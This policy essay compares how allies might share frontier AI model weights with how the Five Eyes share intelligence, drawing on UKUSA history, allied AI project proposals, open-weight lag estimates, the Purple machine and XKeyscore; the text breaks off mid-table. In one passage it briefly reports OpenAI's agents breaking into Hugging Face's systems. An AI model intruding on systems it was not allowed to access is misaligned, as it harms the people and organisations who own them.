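# How sharing frontier AI model weights differs from sharing intelligence among allies

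## The proposal to share AI models as the Five Eyes share intelligence

The Five Eyes is a partnership among the signals-intelligence agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Signals intelligence is information a state gets by intercepting others' communications and, when necessary, breaking their codes. The five agencies have shared much of this intelligence, and many of their methods for collecting it, since the 1940s. Governments now treat the most capable AI models as strategic assets too, and several writers have asked whether allies could share them. The Five Eyes is an obvious precedent to consider, since few democracies have trusted one another with so much for so long.

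### How the partnership began, and who belongs to it

The partnership grew out of wartime meetings between British and American codebreakers that began at Bletchley Park in 1941, as the BBC reported in *Diary reveals birth of secret UK-US spy pact*. *UKUSA Agreement Release*, a catalogue of declassified papers from the US National Security Agency (NSA), includes two agreement texts dated 10 and 23 June 1943. On 5 March 1946 the two countries signed the peacetime agreement on which the partnership still rests. They first called it BRUSA, and the name UKUSA came with an expanded text in 1955, according to NSA (2021). Canada joined the partnership under the agreement in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010).

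The November 1945 draft of the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (ANCIB)'s *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945) is between two boards of intelligence officials, ANCIB for the Americans and the London Signal Intelligence Board for the British, rather than five countries. The Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Commonwealth, were neither parties nor outsiders. London agreed to tell the Americans about its arrangements with Dominion agencies, and the Americans agreed to go through London, or get its approval, before dealing with any Dominion agency except Canada's. Every recipient of the material had to follow the same security rules, which the two boards would write and review together.

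That agency-to-agency character has lasted. When NSA and GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, marked the seventy-fifth anniversary, they described it as the anniversary of their own partnership (GCHQ and NSA, 2021). According to *The Five Eyes Alliance Can't Afford to Stay Small* (Gallagher, 2025), coordination still runs through memoranda of understanding among NSA, GCHQ and their Australian, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. The agencies that promise to share intelligence are therefore the ones that hold it.

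### What there is to share in an AI model

A large AI model is a very long calculation. Software turns an input, such as a question, into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and turns the result back into words. The multipliers are the model's weights. They start out more or less random, and training on enormous quantities of text and practice problems adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs become useful. The developer ends up with a file, which for a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability reached so far) may contain hundreds of billions of numbers or more. Nobody can read the file like a document, but it contains almost everything the developer gained from training.

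To run the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised AI chips, usually many working together, and sends it requests through fairly standard software. Someone who has the weights, the software and enough chips needs nothing further from the developer. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. The cost of writing is the same however many people read the book, while the cost of printing grows with demand. Sharing is therefore attractive because a country that could never afford to train a frontier model might be able to afford to run one.

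"Sharing AI" can mean four quite different things, which demand very different amounts of trust.

| Form of sharing | What the partner receives | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Findings about models | Test results, warnings about dangerous abilities, records of misuse | Wherever the developer or tester runs it |
| Hosted access | Answers to the requests it sends | On the supplier's computers |
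| Sealed deployment | Use of a model on its own territory, inside equipment from which it cannot extract the weights | On the partner's soil, under the supplier's lock |
| Weight transfer | A copy of the weights that it can run and alter itself | Wherever the partner has enough chips |

Most people already use AI through hosted access, in which a program sends a request over the internet through an interface, or API, and gets a reply. Sealed deployment is the least familiar arrangement. The supplier sends the weights in encrypted form, and the chips decrypt them only internally, after a check that the machine is running approved software. The host gets a model nearby that keeps working if the undersea cable fails, and the supplier keeps some control over the weights. This arrangement depends on hardware that can resist tampering by the owners of the building that houses it.

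### Three plans, and what each takes from intelligence sharing

Of the three plans, the oldest relies most on the Five Eyes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that the United States lead a partnership of allied governments and companies to carry out the largest training runs. People often call such schemes a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the comparison is poor because frontier AI has far more military use than CERN's physics. His main model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads. One company acts as main contractor, and allies join in tiers that differ in how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get access.

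Belfield writes that Britain and Canada could contribute their AI talent and their long habit of sharing intelligence with Washington. Intelligence sharing matters more to his argument about security. American officials might fear that admitting allies would make it easier for a rival to steal or sabotage the work. Belfield takes this fear seriously, and in a footnote he cites Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British citizen who spied on the Manhattan Project for the Soviet Union. He answers that the United States already gives highly sensitive military intelligence to its NATO allies, and still more sensitive material to the Five Eyes, and that these allies have satisfied Washington about their security well enough for deep trust to develop. The AI partnership, he says, "could be structured similarly".

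The structure Belfield then sketches is not very similar to the Five Eyes. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would handle their physical, cyber and personnel security. Under the 1945 draft, the British and Americans wrote common rules, and each side handled the shared material under them. Belfield uses the allies' record of trustworthiness in the Five Eyes to support an arrangement in which they would not, at least at first, guard anything.

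Belfield sets out two ways of giving members the finished model. The partnership could host it centrally and give users everywhere access, which he regards as safer against theft and misuse. Or, if security were good enough, it could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which would have to guard them and could adapt the model for local users. He likens this second option to a central plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations, with inspectors who check that nobody diverts it. For AI, the inspectors would watch for illicit copying and for further training that gave the model dangerous abilities. This kind of inspection comes from nuclear diplomacy, whereas Gallagher describes the Five Eyes as safeguarding its material through shared institutional habits and expectations, which are much less formal and took decades to develop.

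Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, starts instead from the aim of giving a coalition of democracies a monopoly on building AGI. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Nine countries would found the project. The paper briefly explains that the five Five Eyes states are included because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are included because the world's supply of advanced chips depends on them.

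Nearly everything else in the plan comes from Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and other countries jointly owned communications satellites from the 1960s. Members would buy equity and vote in proportion to it. The United States would hold 52%, enough to win an ordinary vote alone, and the other founders would hold 15% together. Releasing model weights would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Countries outside the project that agreed to stop training frontier models would get cheap, restricted access to hosted models.

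Forethought's proposal takes only a list of countries from the Five Eyes, and its treatment of the weights has little to do with intelligence practice. If the technique proves feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder one part, so that nobody could decrypt the whole without the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Data centres in the founding countries would have kill switches that every founder's leaders could use. Forethought's concern is that the United States might otherwise seize the data centres once AGI existed. An intelligence partner receives a report that it can read by itself, whereas each founder would hold a fragment that is useless by itself, because the design has to protect the members from one another as well as from outsiders.

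*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) neither mentions the Five Eyes nor draws on it as a model. Its 29 signatories, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write on behalf of what they call AI bridge powers, meaning countries that have researchers, data and computing power but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. Their main precedents are CERN and Airbus, and they also cite the ITER fusion project, Intelsat and the Human Genome Project. These choices make sense because the problem they address is cost. They estimate that a leading training run cost about $480 million in 2025 and project $6.6 billion for 2028, though they warn that the method behind such figures has significant limitations. Countries can split a cost like that by building together, but an intelligence pact would not help them do so.

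They also dislike the position of a recipient, because a bridge power that relies on American or Chinese models depends on a supplier that can restrict or end the service. They would rather members owned a model jointly than got better terms for borrowing one. In a note, they advise members to avoid foreign-owned computers where possible, since whoever controls the machines might cut off access, look at the data or tamper with the model, though they add that better hardware security could change this advice. A supplier considering sealed deployment has the same worry in reverse, because it would be putting its weights into machines that somebody else can physically access.

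Gallagher's own proposal sounds closer to a Five Eyes for AI than any of these. He would bring Japan and Germany into the alliance's work on cyber security and AI, as a trial that might lead to membership. But he proposes joint exercises, secure data exchange and using AI to detect threats, and does not suggest that anyone hand over a model.

### The argument from analogy

None of these writers sets out, step by step, an argument that allies can share weights because they share intelligence. Belfield's reply to the espionage worry comes nearest. Filled in, the argument would go like this:

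1. Allies have shared some of their most sensitive secrets for eighty years, and their losses have been tolerable.
2. Sharing model weights is like sharing those secrets in the respects that matter.
3. So a similar arrangement would work for model weights.

There is good evidence for the opening claim, within limits. Byman (2025), in *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, drew on more than 35 interviews with officials and experts for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He writes that people often hold up the Five Eyes as the gold standard, and cites a senior British official's remark that readers of signals intelligence in London and Washington seldom know which country produced a given report. Whether the losses were tolerable is harder to establish, because the agencies do not publish their damage assessments. The best evidence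 is that the Five Eyes carried on after 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a huge store of secret files, many about the members' joint work. Gallagher writes that the disclosures nearly derailed cooperation with several European partners.

However, the Five Eyes' record is a weak precedent for sharing with other countries, even before considering how models differ from intelligence reports. Byman found that larger groups generally share less, because each member worries about the weakest security in the group, and he treats the Five Eyes as an exception. Gallagher similarly notes that differences in privacy law and in the handling of classified material limited sharing in the Nine Eyes and Fourteen Eyes, looser groupings that add European countries. Four of the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal are outside the Five Eyes, as are Japan, South Korea,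 Taiwan and the continental European countries in Belfield's partnership. Byman lists Japan, South Korea and Germany among the countries with which the United States should begin high-level sharing on selected subjects, which suggests that they are far from it now.

The Five Eyes have a strong record of sharing intelligence among themselves, so the argument for sharing AI models the same way depends on whether weights are enough like intelligence. Differences between the two could weaken the argument, but only if they affect sharing among allies. For example, analysts write intelligence reports and computers calculate weights, but that difference has no bearing on how allies share them.

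A difference between sharing AI models and sharing intelligence counts against the analogy only if it affects something that any sharing arrangement needs. Partners must be willing to share, they must be able to protect what they share from everyone else, and someone must be able to enforce the terms when a partner breaks them. Private ownership of AI models is relevant, for example, because a government cannot promise an ally something that belongs to a company. A difference can also help the case for sharing AI, since a supplier can switch off hosted access to a model but nobody can withdraw a report that an ally has already read.

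Supporters of the analogy can address a difference between weights and intelligence by changing the arrangement. Belfield's proposal keeps the clusters on American soil, and Forethought's splits the encrypted weights. Both designs may be sensible, but the Five Eyes' eighty years of experience come from an arrangement in which each partner held the shared material and the others trusted it to follow the rules. The more a plan departs from that arrangement, the less that experience supports it, and the more it has to rely on its own engineering.

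How closely model sharing resembles Five Eyes intelligence sharing also depends on the form it takes. Findings about a model are reports, and the Five Eyes agencies could probably exchange them under something close to their present rules. Under hosted access, a partner with poor security endangers its own requests and answers, and perhaps its login, but the weights stay with the supplier. Under sealed deployment, the supplier has to trust a machine more than an ally. Weight transfer gives the partner the whole model, so the supplier relies on the partner's good faith and security. This is close to what the Five Eyes members have asked of one another since 1946, though they were sharing intelligence rather than model weights.

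## How quickly reports and models lose their value

Some intelligence has stayed valuable for decades, and a frontier model loses part of its value within months of its release. This weakens the objection to comparing the two, which is that intelligence goes stale while a file of weights stays the same.

Something is perishable if it loses value simply because time passes. A train ticket is perishable because it becomes worthless once the train has gone, even though the paper is intact. When allies share something, its perishability determines how quickly they have to pass it on for it to be useful, and how long the recipient has to guard it.

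### Intelligence that expires and intelligence that lasts

Armed forces assume in their planning that much intelligence expires. When an American military staff requests information, it can set a deadline, called the latest time information is of value. The deadline must leave time for analysts to process the information and for the commander to decide how to respond. Even an accurate answer may be useless if it arrives later. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* makes it the job of intelligence forces to serve commanders "at the right time and place".

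In April 1943 American codebreakers read a Japanese naval signal that gave the itinerary of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's Combined Fleet, for a tour of forward bases on 18 April. American fighters shot down his aircraft over the island of Bougainville that morning. The signal was extremely valuable for a few days, but after the attack it was mainly of historical interest.

Venona was an American project, which British codebreakers later joined, to read the telegrams that Soviet intelligence officers abroad sent to Moscow. Soviet clerks enciphered the telegrams with one-time pads, sheets of random numbers that make a message unbreakable if nobody reuses a sheet. Early in 1942, with the German army deep inside the Soviet Union, the makers of the pads printed some sheets in duplicate. The Americans began work in 1943, found the overlaps, and started to read substantial passages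 in 1946, when many of the telegrams were at least two years old.

Anything those telegrams had revealed about upcoming meetings was long out of date, but they also contained cover names and personal details of Soviet agents, some of whom were still at work. In 1949 the telegrams led investigators to Klaus Fuchs, the Manhattan Project spy whom Belfield mentions in his case for an allied AI partnership. The project remained valuable even after Moscow discovered it. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who worked for the Soviet Union, learned of Venona in 1949. The Soviets could then warn agents, and the diplomat Donald Maclean escaped to Moscow in 1951. But the Soviets could not take back the telegrams the Americans had already copied, and the codebreakers kept working on them until 1980.

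How long a report stays useful depends on how quickly its facts change and how long anyone can act on them. Yamamoto's itinerary described a plan that would be over within days, while the Venona telegrams described people who had spied, a fact that would not change. Most intelligence falls somewhere between these two cases. Agencies go on protecting a report after the commander has finished with it, because an adversary who obtains an expired intercept may learn from it that someone broke the code.

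Some intelligence loses its value quickly, which helps explain why the Five Eyes have standing rules for sharing it. If allies had to negotiate each exchange separately, they would often agree too late for the intelligence to be useful.

### Three values of a model

A model's weights do not change with time, but people who speak of the value of a model may mean any of three things.

One part of a model's value is its usefulness, meaning what it can do for its holder regardless of what anyone else has, and this does not decay. A model that can translate a contract or find the fault in a program this year will do it equally well in ten years, as long as its holder keeps suitable chips and software. Its knowledge of events stops where its training stopped, so it needs fresh documents for anything recent, but it can still work with them.

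Models that are well behind the best can therefore do a lot of work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that had pushed the annualised revenue of Anthropic, a leading American developer, past $65 billion. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek's R1, a celebrated Chinese model of January 2025, for economically valuable work. So a model has to be good enough for a job, but if it is, better models do not make it any worse at that job.

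A model is also valuable for its capability lead, the time by which it is ahead of the best model available to rivals. Leicht's essay *Import Imperatives*, on why middle powers should buy American AI, separates a country's reasons for wanting good AI from its reasons for wanting the best. Good AI makes firms more productive, improves public services and speeds up research, whatever AI other countries have. The best AI matters where a country is competing. Leicht's examples include companies whose foreign rivals have stronger systems and officials who face a flood of AI-written legal filings. He also argues that a country whose AI is weaker than its attackers' accepts an unacceptable security risk. A model's lead shrinks as rivals improve, even if the model itself doesn't change.

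An outdated model can still be dangerous because of particular things it could help somebody do. If it can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the release of a more capable model does not reduce that danger. The danger lasts until the defences against the weapon change.

Leicht writes in the same essay that "you can't stockpile AI capability". He is thinking of countries that depend on a supplier's computers, since every answer uses computing power that the supplier might ration or send elsewhere. A country that held the weights and enough chips could keep a useful model available, but it couldn't preserve any lead the model gave it over other countries.

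### How long a lead lasts

Most of the evidence on leads comes from comparisons with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Any government with enough chips can use the best of these models, so a supplier's lead over a rival state can be no longer than its lead over the best open-weight model.

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been clearly better than that day's best open-weight model, then averaged the time gaps.

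That method is generous to the open-weight models because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test results. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight model's score must be higher outright. In an earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months, so the lag has not obviously been shrinking.

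The gap averaged eight points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and its GPT-5.5 of April 2026. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, five points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research group METR, which is the length of task a model can complete about half the time. If that relation still held, an eight-point gap would mean that the best closed models could complete tasks about three times as long.

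The top-ranked model changes much faster. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it, to June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 successive leaders, which stayed in first place for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 stayed longest, at 98 days. Some of these changes rest on score differences too small to be statistically meaningful, and Epoch expects that ignoring them would moderately lengthen several models' time in first place.

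The seven-week figure describes individual models, not their suppliers. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, lost the lead after 96 days to o1, another OpenAI model. An ally that had received o1-mini would have held the second-best weights from that day, but the United States still had the leading model. The gap between countries is more relevant to a partnership worried about a rival state. According to Epoch AI, every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. That lag covers only models built by Chinese developers, and Chinese agencies could also use open-weight models from elsewhere.

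A security service may worry less about a model's general ability than about specific skills such as hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of hacking skill in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or taking a program apart to see how it works, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI gives this result less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Overall, it estimates that leading open-weight models are four to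 seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

Estimates since then disagree about whether the gap is still closing. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's separate index of hacking skill, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months because the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms and American developers have become better at preventing distillation, in which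 a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on its overall measure. AISI found the same model only five months behind on its short hacking tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

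The published figures probably understate how far open-weight models lag behind the leading ones. Epoch points to evidence that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public tests, and notes that the leading companies do not always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers cannot train for. It found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but it also notes that private testers sometimes run open-weight models through outside services that may degrade them.

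All these figures also describe the past. A model that is four months behind matches the frontier of four months ago, but this doesn't establish that anyone will match today's frontier four months from now. AISI expressly declines to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking skill that it saw in April 2026 in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and in GPT-5.5. That summer, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it significantly below the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A lead of three to nine months fits most of the evidence, with the longer end more likely for models that a developer has not released.

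### How long a danger lasts

An attacker whose model can do what he needs has no reason to care whether a better one exists. He has to worry about the defences, which change faster in some fields than in others.

Software defences can change quickly. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and that selected partners were already using it to find and repair them. In June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Once users repair a vulnerability, no model can exploit it on their machines.

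But publishing a repair does not protect anyone until it is installed. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic of open release who says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The article also reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, so an ageing model can help defenders too.

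Biological defences change more slowly, and sometimes they weaken. They include vaccines, drugs, disease surveillance and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, some of which take years to put in place. Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination as they eliminated the disease, and the last of them had stopped by the mid-1980s. The same working method for making the virus would therefore be more dangerous today than in 1960. A model's ability to help make such a virus could likewise become more dangerous over time.

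### "Reports perish, weights last"

Invented numbers illustrate how differently reports and models lose value. Suppose a tactical report is worth 100 on the day an ally receives it and loses half its remaining value every three days. After 12 days its value has halved four times, to about 6. Suppose also that the ally receives a model with a four-month lead, that the supplier releases nothing further, and that rivals match the model exactly on schedule.

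| Time since sharing | Value of the report | Lead left in the model | Usefulness of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 100 | 4 months | 100 |
| 3 days | 50 | 3.9 months | 100 |
| 12 days | about 6 | 3.6 months | 100 |
| 2 months | practically 0 | 2 months | 100 |
| 4 months | practically 0 | none | 100 |

The second and fourth columns of this table fit quite well with the slogan that reports perish and weights last, but a report like a Venona telegram would not. If such a report had a half-life of ten years, it would still have about 98% of its original value after four months, when the model's lead had gone. Unlike the lead in the table, a real lead ends whenever a rival releases an equal model, and neither the supplier nor the ally knows that date in advance.

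The evidence on lags supports the claim that rivals overtake every frontier model within months, but this shows only that its weights lose their lead. A tax office that uses a model to sort its letters loses nothing when a more capable model appears. The older model also remains as dangerous as before if the one that overtakes it is closed and under its developer's control.

The reply is partly right about the danger when a new open-weight model has the same harmful ability. Attackers could then download that ability instead of stealing it from an ally, so a leak of the ally's copy would add little harm. The world would be no safer, but the partners would have less reason to guard their copy. For hacking, open-weight models might take roughly four to seven months to catch up. That estimate can't be applied to biological weapons, because AISI warns that its results support no inference about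 other abilities.

How much it matters to an ally that a shared model soon loses its lead depends on what the ally wanted it for. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the best systems confer a decisive economic and military advantage. If they do, countries without them are at the mercy of those that have them. If not, countries can manage with models slightly behind the best. Leicht says he has doubted that the lead is decisive, though he thinks the evidence has been moving against that view. If the lead is decisive, an ally would need each new model as it appeared, which would also give the supplier some leverage over the ally. Otherwise, one transfer could serve an ally for years.

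A supplier that accepts the second view can wait before sharing a model, which intelligence agencies can seldom do with tactical reports. It could keep the model to itself until rivals had caught up and then give allies the weights. The supplier would lose little competitive advantage, and the model would still be fully useful to the allies. If the Americans had held back Yamamoto's itinerary for even a week, it would have been of no military use to an ally.

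Waiting to receive the weights would not suit an ally that wanted the model for cyber defence. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the strongest closed models may find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. An ally that receives the weights after four to seven months has missed that time. To get a head start, it needs the model while it is still ahead of open-weight models, when a stolen copy would also be most useful to a rival.

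## The difference between an intelligence report and a working capability

Sharing a model while it is still ahead is risky partly because an ally, or a thief who robs the ally, can do far more with weights than with a report. A report can be used repeatedly, as a model can, although people sometimes explain the difference by saying that reading a report uses it up. A hundred officials can read the same report, and the agency that wrote it still knows everything in it. Yamamoto's itinerary became worthless because his flight was over, not because the Americans had read it.

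A supplier that shares model weights with an ally keeps its own copy, as it would with an intelligence report. Running the model doesn't use up the weights, but each request takes up computing power that could have served another.

More importantly, a report answers a question that somebody has already asked, while whoever holds a model's weights can keep asking the model new ones, including some that the supplier never thought of or would have refused to answer.

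Suppose a navy receives a report from an ally that a foreign shipyard will launch two submarines next year. To find out who makes the batteries, the navy has to ask the ally, which may decline to help. If the navy had the intercept station and the means to read the shipyard's messages, it could look for the battery maker itself. It could also look for things the ally would rather keep hidden, such as the ally's own dealings with the shipyard.

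Analysts can sometimes use old intelligence to answer new questions. The Venona codebreakers went back to the same Soviet telegrams for decades. But they had the raw messages as well as finished reports, and they could still learn only what Soviet officers had chosen to send. A model can work on new material with each request, such as a contract that arrived this morning.

An intelligence report corresponds to a model's output under hosted access, where the partner gets a result and the supplier keeps the system that produced it. The weights correspond to the collection or codebreaking system behind the report, so it is misleading to compare a report with a file of weights. The match between reports and outputs isn't exact, because a partner with hosted access chooses the questions, which is more like asking an allied agency to look into something than reading what it decided to send. Those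 questions also pass through the supplier's computers, whereas someone reading a report need not tell the agency that wrote it what they are interested in.

If hosted access is like sharing reports and weight transfer is like sharing the systems that produce them, the Five Eyes' long record of exchanging reports is good evidence about hosted access but much weaker evidence about weight transfer. Cases in which intelligence partners gave each other the systems themselves are more useful for judging weight transfer.

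### The Purple machine

In 1941 the United States gave Britain a machine for deciphering Purple, the American name for the cipher Japan used for its most sensitive diplomatic messages. The US Army's Signal Intelligence Service had worked on the cipher for more than eighteen months before producing its first two complete decrypts on 27 September 1940 (Sherman 2016, *The First Americans*). To do this, the service built a replica of the Japanese machine. According to the NSA, the Americans made three at first. The Army and Navy kept one each, and the third, originally meant for codebreakers in Hawaii, went to Britain.

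The Americans therefore gave up a machine they wanted elsewhere. Copying a model's weights costs the supplier practically nothing, so any reluctance to share them comes from concern about what somebody might do with them.

American officials argued over the exchange for weeks. Spencer Akin, who headed the Army service, and William Friedman, its chief codebreaker, proposed to trade codebreaking information with Britain item for item, but to share nothing about America's own ciphers. Laurance Safford, who ran the Navy's codebreaking unit, objected to nearly everything except exchanging intercepted messages. By October the Army's intelligence chief reported that the Navy feared the British would use American methods to break American codes. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, then got the Navy Secretary to agree and, a day later, President Roosevelt.

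The Navy was afraid of sharing methods. That fear would have made little sense for the replica, which worked on one Japanese cipher and could not be used on American messages. But someone who understood how the Americans had broken Purple might apply that knowledge to other ciphers. The weights of a general model are a working machine, like the replica, but they can be applied as broadly as a method, including for purposes that would hurt the supplier. Stimson could deal with the problem by ruling that nothing about American codes should go to the British. A model's abilities are much harder to divide in that way.

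The British were cautious as well. In November 1940 Alastair Denniston, the chief of Bletchley Park, argued that Britain could not immediately hand over its progress against German and Italian ciphers without reservation. When four American officers arrived early in 1941, the British had put Enigma, the German military cipher, off limits. The Americans had brought more than half a ton of codebreaking documents and machinery, according to Driscoll (2011). Abraham Sinkov, who led the group, recalled in an NSA oral history that his colleague Leo Rosen concentrated on showing the British the Purple machine.

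Sherman writes that the disclosure and the gift persuaded the British to reverse their position. They explained their success against Enigma and the engineering of the bombe, the machine they used to attack it. Sinkov believed that this saved the Americans two years of intense work, although some American intelligence officers apparently doubted whether the mission had succeeded.

In the Purple exchange, allies did share capabilities, and they did so before the two governments were used to trusting each other, but it was a trade. Sherman thinks that without Purple the Americans would most likely have sailed "with precious little to offer". A middle power that asks for a frontier model usually has no comparable model to give back. It would have to offer something else, such as money, data, test results or sites for data centres, and the Purple exchange does not show whether a supplier would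 accept those.

### Products and methods in the UKUSA Agreement

When Britain and the United States wrote a peacetime agreement, they made separate rules for the products of codebreaking and for the methods behind them. The minutes of the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (1945) for 1 November record the argument. Sir Edward Travis, the head of the British delegation, said he had authority to arrange complete collaboration and that any exception could only lead to suspicion. Admiral Joseph Redman, who chaired the meeting, replied that the British could not expect an agreement on complete exchange. The American Navy wanted to be free to withhold methods without British consent. Travis said he would accept this if he had to, but would need to refer it to London.

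The officials found it hard to distinguish the products of codebreaking from its methods. General Preston Corderman of the US Army warned that technicians would regard methods as at least by-products of codebreaking and would find the distinction confusing. The Navy's representatives proposed defining the products as recovered codes and ciphers. Even under that narrow definition, a product is more than a report, because someone who has a recovered code can read later messages sent in it. The officials left the definition out because a separate paragraph would let either side withhold information about methods anyway.

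The two rules appear in an October 1956 redraft in the released file of the London Signals Intelligence Board's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955). In paragraph 4, which covers products, the parties agree to exchange the results of six kinds of work, from collecting foreign messages to deciphering and translating them. Either party can exclude a piece of work only if the other agrees.

In paragraph 5, the parties also agree to unrestricted exchange of information on methods and techniques, but either may withhold information when "its special interests so require". The withholding party does not need the other's agreement. It must only notify the other and describe what it is withholding in what it considers enough detail to convey the significance. The drafts that the officials discussed in November 1945 did not require this notice. In both paragraphs the parties say they intend to keep exceptions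 to an absolute minimum.

Under the UKUSA Agreement, the founding agreement of the Five Eyes, each partner needed permission to withhold a decrypted message but could decide alone to withhold its decryption method. If weights are more like the codebreaking system than the decrypted message, an AI agreement with the same terms would require a supplier to share its model's answers but allow it to withhold the model. A treaty that required members to hand over weights would go further than the UKUSA Agreement did.

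A supporter of sharing weights could fairly respond that paragraph 5 made openness the rule and secrecy the exception. According to the NSA's account of the wartime partnership, the two countries shared "not only product but also techniques" in every part of the work. The agencies have not published how often either used the exception in peacetime, so its practical importance is unknown.

The redraft also covers equipment, which is perhaps closer to weights than information about methods, since that would be more like the recipe for training a model. An agency could convey a device to its partner as a gift, loan, sale or rental, or by "rendering available", on terms the agencies would settle each time. An agency that lent or rented out a device could expect to get it back, but a supplier of weights cannot know whether a partner that returns the file has kept a copy. If "rendering available"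 meant letting the partner use the device where it stood, the modern counterpart is hosted access.

### XKeyscore in Germany

The NSA has also supplied software to a country outside the Five Eyes. In April 2013 it signed terms with Germany's foreign and domestic intelligence services, the BND and the BfV, under which the BfV would receive XKeyscore. Zeit Online's *NSA helps German domestic intelligence agency* (2015) published the terms. XKeyscore filters large quantities of intercepted communications so that analysts can find material related to what they already know and discover new sources. The BfV would run it on German equipment and choose its own searches, so this case is closer to a transfer of weights than the Purple machine was.

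The NSA supplied the program through the BND, which would install and maintain it and train the BfV's staff. The BfV would pay for the hardware. It promised to follow German law, to avoid uses reasonably likely to target Americans, and not to pass on the equipment or technical information without the NSA's written permission. It also promised to share with the NSA "to the maximum extent possible" all data relevant to the NSA's mission.

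The arrangement relied on good faith, since its terms created no legally enforceable rights and the parties agreed not to take disputes to any court. Either side could end it by written notice, but no clause then required the BfV to return or delete the software.

The NSA had its own reasons for accepting such loose terms. An internal NSA note, *Provision of XKeyscore to BfV*, explains that the software would expand the BfV's ability to support the NSA against counter-terrorism targets that both were pursuing. Die Zeit's *A Dubious Deal with the NSA* (2015) called the bargain "data in exchange for software". German searches could produce information for the NSA, so it gained from the program's use as well as from the goodwill it earned by charging no fee. A developer that hands over weights gets no such return unless it negotiates one, such as a right to records of misuse or the partner's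 test results.

The internal note also explains why the BND was involved. A partner without technical experience might accidentally endanger interests connected with the NSA's codebreaking, whereas the BND already knew how to protect them. The worry was about competence rather than loyalty, and a model's supplier would have the same worry about a friendly ministry that had never guarded anything so valuable.

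XKeyscore is a narrower tool than a frontier model, because it only finds what is in the data that its user already has. The comparison looks like this:

| | Purple replica | XKeyscore | Weights of a general model |
|---|---|---|---|
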